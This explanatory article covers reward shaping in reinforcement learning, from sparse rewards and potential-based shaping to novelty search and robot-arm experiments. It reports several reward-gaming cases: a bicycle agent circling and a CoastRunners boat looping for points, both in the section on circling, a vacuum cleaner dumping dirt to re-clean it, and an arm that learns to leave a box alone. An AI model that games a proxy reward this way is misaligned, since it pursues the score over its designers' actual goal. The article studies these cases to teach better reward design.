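# Reward shaping by human designers: how intermediate rewards encode beliefs about the solution

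## What a reward function is and why designers add intermediate rewards

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer could reward a program only for finishing a long task. With shaping, the designer adds smaller rewards along the way for moves that look like progress. Engineers have used the technique on simulated vehicles, robots, game-playing programs and language models, often with good results. But the added rewards also encode the designer's opinion of how to reach the goal, and training pushes the program to act on that opinion even where it is mistaken.

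### A robot that has to leave a building

Suppose a robot starts somewhere inside an office building and has to get out. The learning program that controls it is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here is the junction of corridors where the robot is standing. The agent picks an action, left or right. The robot then arrives at a new junction, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A simple one would give 1 when the robot leaves through the front door and 0 at every other step. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy, which may involve chance (at this junction, turn left 70% of the time). The agent learns by changing its policy so that it receives more reward.

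"More" needs a stretch of time to refer to. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, define the return as the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, usually with later rewards counted at a discount:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and a robot that leaves the building in 20 steps gets the same return as one that takes 20,000. Sutton and Barto use this problem in an exercise where a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, but doesn't improve, and the student has to work out why. With γ = 0.9, leaving in 20 steps gives a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, and leaving in 40 gives about 0.016, so the robot gets a higher return by leaving sooner. A reward of −1 for every step before escape has a similar effect.

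The remaining basic term is value, the return an agent can expect if it starts from a state and follows a given policy. Reward and value differ almost everywhere in the building. Reaching the junction beside the front door earns 0, but the value there is 1 for a robot that takes the shortest route, because the next step leads outside. Reaching a junction 20 steps from the door also earns 0, and the value there is 0.135. Much of the trouble with intermediate rewards comes from confusing reward with value.

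### Why a rare reward teaches so little

The reward for leaving the building is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, in this case only on success. A dense reward arrives at most or all steps. A harder version of the building shows the problem with sparse rewards. The way out now passes 20 junctions, a wrong turn at any of them leads into a wing with no exit, and after 20 steps somebody carries the robot back to the start. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of turns leads out. A robot that turns at random will succeed about once in a million runs, and even after a million runs there is more than a one-in-three chance that it has never succeeded. Every failed run returns 0, whether the robot made 19 correct turns before a wrong one or went wrong at the first junction, so failed runs give the learning algorithm no basis for preferring one turn to another.

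Researchers use this structure as a test. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes one called deep sea, set on an N × N grid. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per run. In the version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), the agent sinks one row per step and must move right every time to reach a treasure, but each move right carries a small penalty. Until it first finds the treasure, all its experience therefore favours going left. An agent that explores at random needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with N on average, but one that plans its exploration over many steps may need a number that grows only polynomially.

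Language models have the same problem. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to one problem, a checker gives each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the answers that beat the group's average. If every answer fails, none beats the average and the model doesn't change. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 74% of the groups gave no learning signal on a set of programming problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The engineers got the training to run stably, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and by the time they stopped, the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

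Two studies suggest that rewarding only complete success works poorly when a model almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the complete line. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned. The two models also differed in size, so these figures don't establish a clear threshold, but work on video-generating models points in the same direction. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a success-only reward was informative enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often, but of little use for puzzles it almost never solved.

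### The shaping reward and the belief inside it

A designer who knows the way out of the harsh building can fix the problem by giving the robot a reward of 1 for each correct turn. The robot can then learn one junction at a time. If a turn earns no immediate reward, the robot takes the other turning on its next run, so it gets out by the twenty-first run.

These extra payments are a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that a designer adds to guide or speed up learning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat what the agent receives as a sum:

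received reward = true reward + shaping reward

The true reward measures only what the designer wants achieved. Training uses a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward because of shaping or for other reasons. Often there is no exact true reward to begin with. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is coarse or an imperfect stand-in for the objective.

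The fix worked because the designer knew the route. An ideal intermediate reward would measure how much closer each step brings the robot to success, meaning how much the step raises the value of the robot's position under the best policy. The central difficulty of shaping is that computing this requires knowing the best policy or something close to it, and a designer who knew the best policy could simply program it. A designer who does not know the solution has to rely on a belief about it instead. For example, a designer who believes the exit is on a lower floor rewards the robot for going downstairs. If the stairs lead to a locked basement, training will send the robot there.

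Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward for the film quotation with one based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's output from the target. For a competition mathematics problem, they had a second language model give partial credit for any of five components of the correct solution. They conclude that a dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it would almost never have produced by itself. This is good evidence for shaping, but they built the rewards from the answers, and they call their mathematical set-up idealised largely for this reason.

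Designers can instead try to measure progress automatically. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried this on a puzzle in which a small language model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. One method they tested has the model continue several times from each intermediate step, and credits the step if it changes how often the model succeeds. The model never succeeded from any step, so no step earned credit. They then used stronger models, which could solve the puzzle 65% or 85% of the time, to estimate the credit. At least half of the steps now earned some, but the model in training still failed, often filling its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training for their estimates to help it.

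Leaving the reward alone and mixing in easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, did work. When the easier graphs had only two branches, however, the model learned to try two branches and then give up. So choosing the practice tasks also involves a guess about what the solution requires, but the reward is still for the right answer.

The mountain car, a test problem from 1990, shows how a sensible belief can fail. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. In the standard version, the engine can add at most 0.001 to the car's velocity per step, while gravity reduces it by up to 0.0025 on the steepest stretch. If the car starts at rest at the bottom and drives forward at full throttle, it covers a little over a quarter of the distance to the goal, then stalls and rolls back. To reach the top, it first has to reverse up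 the opposite slope, away from the goal, and gather speed on the way down.

The usual reward in this problem is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. This reward is dense, since it arrives at every step, but it doesn't indicate which way to go until the car has reached the top once. A designer might therefore add a reward for being close to the goal. Getting closer is the right approach on most journeys, but here the added reward drops when the car correctly backs away from the goal to build up speed. A designer who already knew that the solution is to build up energy could instead reward the car's total energy, kinetic plus potential, which rises whenever the engine pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

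### Ends, means and the textbook advice

In the mountain car problem, getting closer to the goal is useful only if it leads to reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants only as means to something else. In its example, an AI assistant learns Alice's tastes by watching what she picks, and it sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. She might make that same choice because she enjoys vegetables more, or because she believes they are better for her health, even though she dislikes them and loves ice cream. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

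Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing reward with value. If Alice eats vegetables because she expects them to improve her health, they have value but little or no reward. An assistant that treats them as reward has turned her belief about nutrition into one of her goals. A designer who rewards the mountain car for being close to the goal likewise turns a belief about how to reach it into a goal. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers often do this knowingly, because dense rewards for means can produce useful behaviour sooner than sparse rewards for ends.

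The two standard textbooks advise against rewarding an agent for how it pursues a goal. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." They would reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and lose the game. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their general AI textbook, Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. It can maximise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They would rather award a point for each clean square at each time step. That reward is dense, arriving at every step, so the advice concerns what a reward measures rather than how often it arrives.

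Designers who follow this advice can still use what they know. In a footnote, Sutton and Barto say such knowledge is better placed in the agent's initial policy or its initial value estimates. Learning can correct a bad starting point, but if the reward is bad, the agent keeps learning to maximise it. The mountain car problem has a well-known solution of this kind. The agent starts with an estimated value of 0 for everything, which is far too optimistic when each step gives a reward of −1. Wherever the car spends time turns out worse than expected, so it keeps trying new positions and speeds until it swings its way out, with no hint about direction.

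Designers still depart from the advice, mostly because on many tasks an agent rewarded only for the outcome learns nothing. Two widely used sets of simulated robot tasks, ManiSkill and HumanoidBench, come with dense rewards that their developers wrote by hand. The ManiSkill rewards typically combine a distance term with a success bonus. *RDA* (2026), a study of automatic reward design, treats these as the strong human baseline and the success-only reward as the lower bound.

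Knox and colleagues observe that in car driving, much of what makes a drive good or bad is known only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. They add that there is no agreed true reward for driving, so it is not always clear which terms measure the outcome and which only guide the driver. They found shaping in most of the published driving rewards they reviewed. One family of shaping rewards provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but a designer has to know of it and keep to its form.

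The drawbacks of shaping are also harder to see than its benefits. Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching it and adjusting the numbers. Knox and colleagues warn that a change that makes the agent learn faster may also lower the best performance it can ever reach. A designer who looks only at learning speed will see an improvement and won't notice if this has happened.

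## A bicycle that rode in circles, and when added rewards are safe

The best-known case of a shaping reward that drew an agent away from its task involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright while riding to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner falls over long before covering a kilometre, so a reward for arrival alone would have been extremely sparse. In their first experiments, they therefore gave the agent a reward whenever it rode towards the goal, and riding away cost it nothing.

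The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The original passage, reproduced in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), puts the circles around the starting point, though some later accounts put them around the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward had encouraged the circling.

The circling bicycle gets closer to the goal for half of each lap and further away for the other half. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 50 metres then earns about 100 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, once. After eleven laps the circling bicycle has earned more than that, and it can keep circling to earn more.

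Randløv and Alstrøm correctly believed that a bicycle has to ride towards the goal to reach it. Their mistake was in how they rewarded progress towards it, whereas a designer who rewards the mountain car for closeness has the wrong idea of the solution. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined problem.

Eighteen years later, an agent trained to play a commercial video game also went in circles. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score points by hitting targets along the course and get none directly for progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a large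 circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description is slightly generous, because the points were the whole reward, which included nothing for finishing. If each target had vanished permanently after one hit, the circling would have stopped, but the agent would still have had no particular reason to win the race. The repair described below protects a true reward from the side effects of shaping, but it can't supply one that the designer left out.

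### A loop with numbers

Both agents found a positive cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. The smallest such loop needs only two squares of a corridor. Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for each step closer to a goal and nothing for a step away. The agent can move back and forth between the square next to the goal and the one a step farther away, earning 1 point every two steps until the run ends. People who train an agent by praising it often create such loops too.

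The designer can instead assign each square a number, called its potential, equal to minus the distance to the goal, and reward the agent with the change in that number. A step away from the goal then subtracts exactly as much reward as a step closer adds.

| Move | 1 for closer, 0 for away | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 square away to 2 | 0 | −1 |
| From 2 squares away to 1 | +1 | +1 |
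| One full loop | +1 | 0 |
| 100 loops | +100 | 0 |

Discounting does not fix the one-sided reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent next to the goal that turns back and shuttles forever has a return of 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + …, or about 49.7. Stepping into the goal earns 1 point plus any bonus for success. The best policy never reaches the goal unless that bonus is larger than about 48.7.

Penalizing the agent for each step may not help either. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn it 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can earn more than the 100 points at the goal by repeating this loop enough times. If it also loses 3 points for the step back, it loses 2 points per loop, the same as before the bonus was added.

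### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem, and traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping to rewards that lacked the right form. Let Φ be any rule that assigns a potential to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds this to its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

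The policies that are best with the extra reward are then exactly the policies that are best without it.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its return counts the first extra reward in full, the next one multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ²:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

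The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and the same happens all the way along. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term if the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This cancellation, called telescoping, happens along every path, so the result holds even if the environment or the policy is random.

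The corridor with γ = 0.99 illustrates the cancellation. On the square next to the goal, the potential is −1. An agent that steps into the goal, where the potential is 0, receives an extra reward of 1. An agent that shuttles back and forth forever receives extra rewards that alternate between −0.98 and 1.01, and their discounted total is also exactly 1. The two policies therefore differ only in the prize for reaching the goal, so any prize above zero makes stepping into the goal the better policy.

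*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of policies for any potential function, even an incorrect one. If a designer wrongly believes that the exit is in the basement and gives the basement the highest potential in the building, the best policy is still to leave by the front door.

Ng and colleagues also showed that if a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Such a reward may lead to worse policies, they write, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task: its states and actions, where each action leads, and what reward follows. The reward may still be harmless in the task at hand. For example, giving the robot 1 point for each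 correct turn was safe because its building gave it no way to go back and repeat a turn. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by working out, for any given task, all the changes to the reward that leave the best policies unchanged. A designer has to know how the task works to use that larger set, but not to use a potential.

### Choosing a potential means guessing the solution

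The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, written V*. In the office building, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for leaving, the junction beside the front door has a value of 1, the next one back 0.9, and the one behind that 0.81. If the designer uses these values as the potential, a robot at the junction with value 0.9 receives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for moving towards the door and 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 for moving away. When it leaves the building, it gains the reward of 1 but loses the potential of 1, so it again receives 0.

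Every best action therefore earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the reward immediately shows whether a turn was correct. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its worth the reward horizon, and argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening it. A shaping reward equal to the gain in value reduces the horizon to one step, the minimum.

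A designer who knew V* would not need shaping, so in practice the designer has to guess it, and the guess reflects beliefs about the solution. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, which Klassen describes, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the other and lost 1 point per step. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues guessed that the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, counting distance along rows and columns. This was a good guess because the grid had no walls. In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose by the same amount with each flag, as if each leg took about equally long.

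With Ng and colleagues' method, the designer still has to guess what counts as progress toward the solution. A wrong guess can slow learning, but the best policy under the added rewards is still the best policy for the original task.

### A belief that experience can overwrite

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how a potential affects a learning agent. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that will follow each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

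Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its Q-value for every action in a state s starts out higher by Φ(s). If both have the same first experience, a move from s to s′, they make the same correction to their estimates. The shaped learner's reward includes an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other learner's correction includes the same γΦ(s′) because its estimate for the next state is higher, and the same −Φ(s) because it subtracts a higher estimate for the current state. The same holds at every later step, so the two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions, as almost all do, behaves the same way in both cases.

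Sutton and Barto's textbook suggests putting prior knowledge into the initial value estimates instead of the reward. Adding a potential-based reward has the same effect.

It also explains why a false belief does so much less damage in a potential. Suppose the designer thinks the exit is in the basement, but the robot can only try a locked door there, which ends the run. If the designer gives a bonus of 3 for each arrival in the basement, more experience only makes the robot's estimate of 3 more accurate. If the designer instead assigns the basement a potential of 3, the robot behaves as though it had initially estimated that trying the door was worth 3. Each failed try pulls that estimate towards 0. If the algorithm corrects a tenth of the error each time, the estimate falls below 0.3 after 22 wasted runs, and the robot then looks elsewhere.

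Wiewiora concluded that where an algorithm keeps its estimates in a table, the designer may as well set the table's initial values instead of using shaping. Most current agents use neural networks rather than tables. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that it can be difficult to program prior knowledge into such an agent before it begins to learn, which is one reason to express the knowledge as a reward.

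Designers sometimes revise the potential during training, for instance as a model's judgement of progress improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this still leaves the best policies unchanged, but the shaping is no longer equivalent to changing the starting estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that in current systems, which reuse stored experience and rescale rewards automatically, the guarantee about the best policies holds only under further conditions.

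### Runs that end

The cancellation leaves one term at the end of the path, γᵀΦ(s_T). It fades away in a run that goes on forever, but it can matter in the many tasks that end after a few dozen steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the shaping reward adds a new state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on the next move. If the run ends on arrival, the agent keeps the potential, so it could gain by ending in a trapdoor with a high potential. Grześ showed in 2017 that the problem goes away if every terminal state has a potential of zero, whether the run ended in success or disaster.

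This rule restores the theorem, but it can also reward an agent for entering a bad terminal state. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, so every nonterminal state has a negative potential. Any step into a terminal state then raises the potential to zero, even if that state is a pit of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, studied this case on a 9 × 9 grid, where an agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava halfway along the route earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

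Over a whole run, an agent that dies and an agent that arrives collect the same discounted total from shaping, so dying is never the best policy. But shaping can still make an agent die more often before it has learned a good policy. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of runs with the straight-line potential ended in lava, against 23% of runs without shaping. When the agent could see only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid instead of 7 × 7, the figures were 58% and 19%. In a simulation these deaths only waste time, but a physical robot might be destroyed during that phase of training.

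Practice differs for training runs that stop because time is up. Müller and Kudenko require a potential of zero there too, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential. Their runs last up to 324 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the leftover term at the time limit is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### How fast the agent learns

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how long an agent takes to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful part of the environment. Wiewiora reached the same conclusion from the equivalence between shaping and initial estimates. When an agent must reach a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic estimates keep that growth polynomial,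 at least when actions have predictable results.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments test the form of a shaping reward separately from the quality of the guess it encodes. They ran each version of the reward ten times per task. In one version, as in the bicycle experiment, the agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal in a straight line and lost nothing for retreating. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs with this bonus, ten on the lava task and ten on an easier one with a wall in place of the lava. With discounting, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

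Using the same straight-line distance as a potential removed this fault. On the wall task, with the larger view, agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests. On the lava task they succeeded in 61%, compared with 76% for agents with no shaping, a difference that may be due to chance. The potential was safe but of no evident help there, because the straight line to the goal often leads into the lava. A potential based on the shortest route through the gap raised success to 93%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed that route from the complete map, which the agent never saw, so the most helpful shaping relied on a solution they already had.

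Even the shortest-route potential could do harm. On the wall task with the smaller view, all ten agents without shaping learned, but three of the ten with this potential moved in loops and never learned. One possible cause is that negative potentials can reward standing still. An agent five squares from the goal receives 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 points for each step it stays put. These rewards don't change the ranking of policies over a full run, but learning algorithms respond to individual steps and short stretches. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, so that standing still lost reward. Two of ten runs still failed, and they consider the cause unresolved.

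Müller and Kudenko had proposed this kind of shift for a related reason. An agent learns from how a reward compares with its current estimate, so the effect of a potential depends on the agent's initial estimates. They demonstrated this on a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, V*, under which the right action earns 0. When all estimates started at or very near 0, the agent learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, every action does worse than estimated, including the right one, and the agent has to work through them all. If they start at −1, even a wrong action does better than estimated, and the agent may stick with it.

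Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward of each ordinary step by a fixed amount, and a designer can choose the constant so that this change cancels the mismatch. In Müller and Kudenko's grid tests with a reward only at the goal, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting estimates. Adding a constant was less reliable when the agent lost 1 point on every step. A large constant also makes the potential jump further to reach zero at the end of a run, and some agents kept returning to a spot where an earlier run had timed out.

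They also tried the mountain car, using its speed as the potential. Speed is a better guess than closeness to the goal, but it is still imperfect because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. Agents learned the task reliably with no shift or with a shift that offset the penalty of 1 point per step, and they did best with the offsetting shift. Other constant shifts failed. A designer can therefore have a sensible belief, express it in the safe form, and still see no benefit because of a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

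Potential-based shaping may speed up learning only slightly on complex robots, even when everything works. Most early tests used grids and other simple systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal improvement in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the weights the designers gave them, which helps people who tune rewards by trial and error. This fits the theorem, since doubling a potential cannot change which policy is best, as doubling the weight on an ordinary bonus can. Other researchers have since tried to train agents to learn when to ignore a poor shaping reward.

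### Shaping as a correction to the agent's own beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues, including Russell, a co-author of the 1999 paper, offer a more general account of when added rewards help. Every learning algorithm starts with some implicit estimate of what each situation is worth, if only because its designers had to set the initial numbers to something. An added reward is useful when it corrects errors in those estimates. For example, a bonus for being near the goal can make up for estimates that are too low there, and a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far can make up for estimates that are too high. On this view, the designer has to be right about both the task and what the agent currently gets wrong. Müller and Kudenko's experiments with starting estimates also suggest this.

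They divide the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its physical position if it had learned nothing so far. The value of information is the improvement that comes from what it has learned. An agent that searches an empty wing of a maze finds no reward, but the information is valuable because the agent now has less left to search.

Many designers reward agents for unpredictable observations to encourage such searches. This bonus reflects a belief that surprise leads to useful knowledge. That belief is false for a television that changes channels at random. The agent may keep watching because the picture stays unpredictable, even though it learns nothing that would raise its return.

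A potential that depends only on the agent's current state can't measure what the agent has learned, so Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history of the agent's experience. For example, it could be the number of different states visited so far. They proved that such a potential never changes which learning algorithm is best across a family of tasks. For an ordinary agent that has to settle on a policy for a single task, they proved that the added reward is safe if the potential also never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential has to level off, and from then on the extra reward is practically the same at every step, whatever the agent does.

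The count of visited states meets both conditions in any finite building. Lidayan and colleagues also converted an existing curiosity bonus into this form to counter the television problem. For the mountain car, they used their two kinds of value to design a potential, and found that it improved exploration without leading the agent to maximise the added reward and neglect the real one.

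## Rewarding closeness to the goal in mazes and robot arms

A designer who doesn't know how to solve a task often still knows where it ends, such as the exit of a maze or the target spot for a box on a table, and can reward the agent for getting near it. Closeness to the goal is probably the most common guess about progress, and it is easy to use because measuring distance doesn't require knowing the route. It can mislead the agent for the same reason, since straight-line distance doesn't account for obstacles or for routes that first lead away from the goal, as in the mountain car task.

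### Closeness against novelty in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured how badly this guess can fail. Their simulated robot had six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley evolved the network instead of training it by reinforcement learning. A program kept a population of 250 networks, ran each one in the maze for a fixed time, scored it, and bred new networks from the high scorers. The score plays the role of a reward, so the experiment is relevant to shaping too.

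Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring robots. The closeness score was higher when a robot finished its run nearer the goal. The novelty score ignored the goal and measured how far the robot's endpoint was from the endpoints of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones. As a control, they tried random scores.

| Runs that solved the maze | Closeness | Novelty | Random scores |
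|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

Selecting for closeness to the goal worked in the medium maze, but it needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 when selecting for novelty. The hard maze has blind alleys that lead towards the goal, and the route to the goal passes through areas that score much worse. There, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random, because the robots collected in the blind alleys.

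Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to a hard goal often don't resemble the goal. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers further in before you can pull them out. A network that has learned to follow a corridor away from the goal may be one small change from a solution, but a program that rewards closeness gives it a low score and discards it. A program that rewards novelty keeps it, because few robots have finished where it does. They also argue that the problem is worse for harder goals, because people know less in advance about what the stepping stones look like.

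A second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, had a similar result. Selecting for distance travelled produced robots that covered 2.9 metres on average in 15 seconds, and over 40% of those runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. Selecting for new patterns of movement raised the average to 4.0 metres. Distance travelled was the actual objective, so selecting for even an accurate measure of success can be a poor way to achieve it.

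The success of novelty search probably depends less on how many new things there are to try than on how easily a robot can do something new without learning anything useful. The bottom row of the table shows the problem. With two outer walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new just by wandering off across empty ground, which taught it nothing about mazes. A large number of possible behaviours doesn't seem to be a problem by itself. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, they enlarged the space of possible behaviours enormously, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly.

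A designer who rewards novelty must also decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished. When they instead treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, presumably because robots in different parts of the maze now counted as the same. They don't claim that novelty search is better in general, and suggest using it to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it.

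### A robot arm that left the box alone

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested distance rewards on a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a target spot on a table while its fingers were locked. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target out of the arm's reach. In the lifting task, it had to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. The target changed from run to run, and the agent received the target's position as an input.

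The success-only reward was −1 for every step on which the object was not at the target and 0 when it was. A standard learning algorithm solved none of the tasks with this reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues then added hindsight experience replay. When the arm pushes the box to the wrong spot, the algorithm stores the run twice, once as it happened and once as if that spot had been the target. The second copy counts as a success, so the agent learns something about how to push a box there, and over many runs it learns to reach targets in general. With this change the agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly, though the lifting task was made easier by starting half of its training runs with the box already in the gripper.

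Next they replaced the success-only reward with rewards based on distance:

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

Here g is the target, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step. With λ = 0 the agent loses reward according to the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it gains reward for reducing that distance. The exponent p determines whether the distance is squared. No version worked on any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping the large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

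Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the distance reward measures something different from success. For example, if the tolerance is 7 cm and the penalty is the squared final distance, an arm that always leaves the box 8 cm from the target never succeeds and has an average penalty of 64. An arm that puts the box exactly on target four times in five, and 30 cm away the fifth time, has an average penalty of 180, so it gets a lower average reward than the arm that always fails.

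The other explanation is that distance rewards penalize clumsy attempts, which are all a beginner can make. If the box is 20 cm from the target, a 10 cm shove in a random direction raises the squared distance from 400 to 500 cm² on average. The agent is penalized less for leaving the box alone, and in some of the experiments it learned not to touch it. Under the success-only reward, a shove in the wrong direction earns the same reward as doing nothing.

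*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used similar arm tasks and added a simulated hand that had to turn objects. Hindsight replay still did best with success-only rewards, but this time it could also learn from distance rewards. Without hindsight replay, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from. So the complete failure in 2017 was partly due to the set-up, and the best reward depends on the learning algorithm.

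Plappert and colleagues give two further reasons for the advantage of success-only rewards. A network can estimate future reward more easily if it only has to separate success from failure than if it has to predict distances and angles. A distance reward also pushes the agent towards one strategy. It favours turning an object towards the target straight away, even though it may be best to get a proper grip first.

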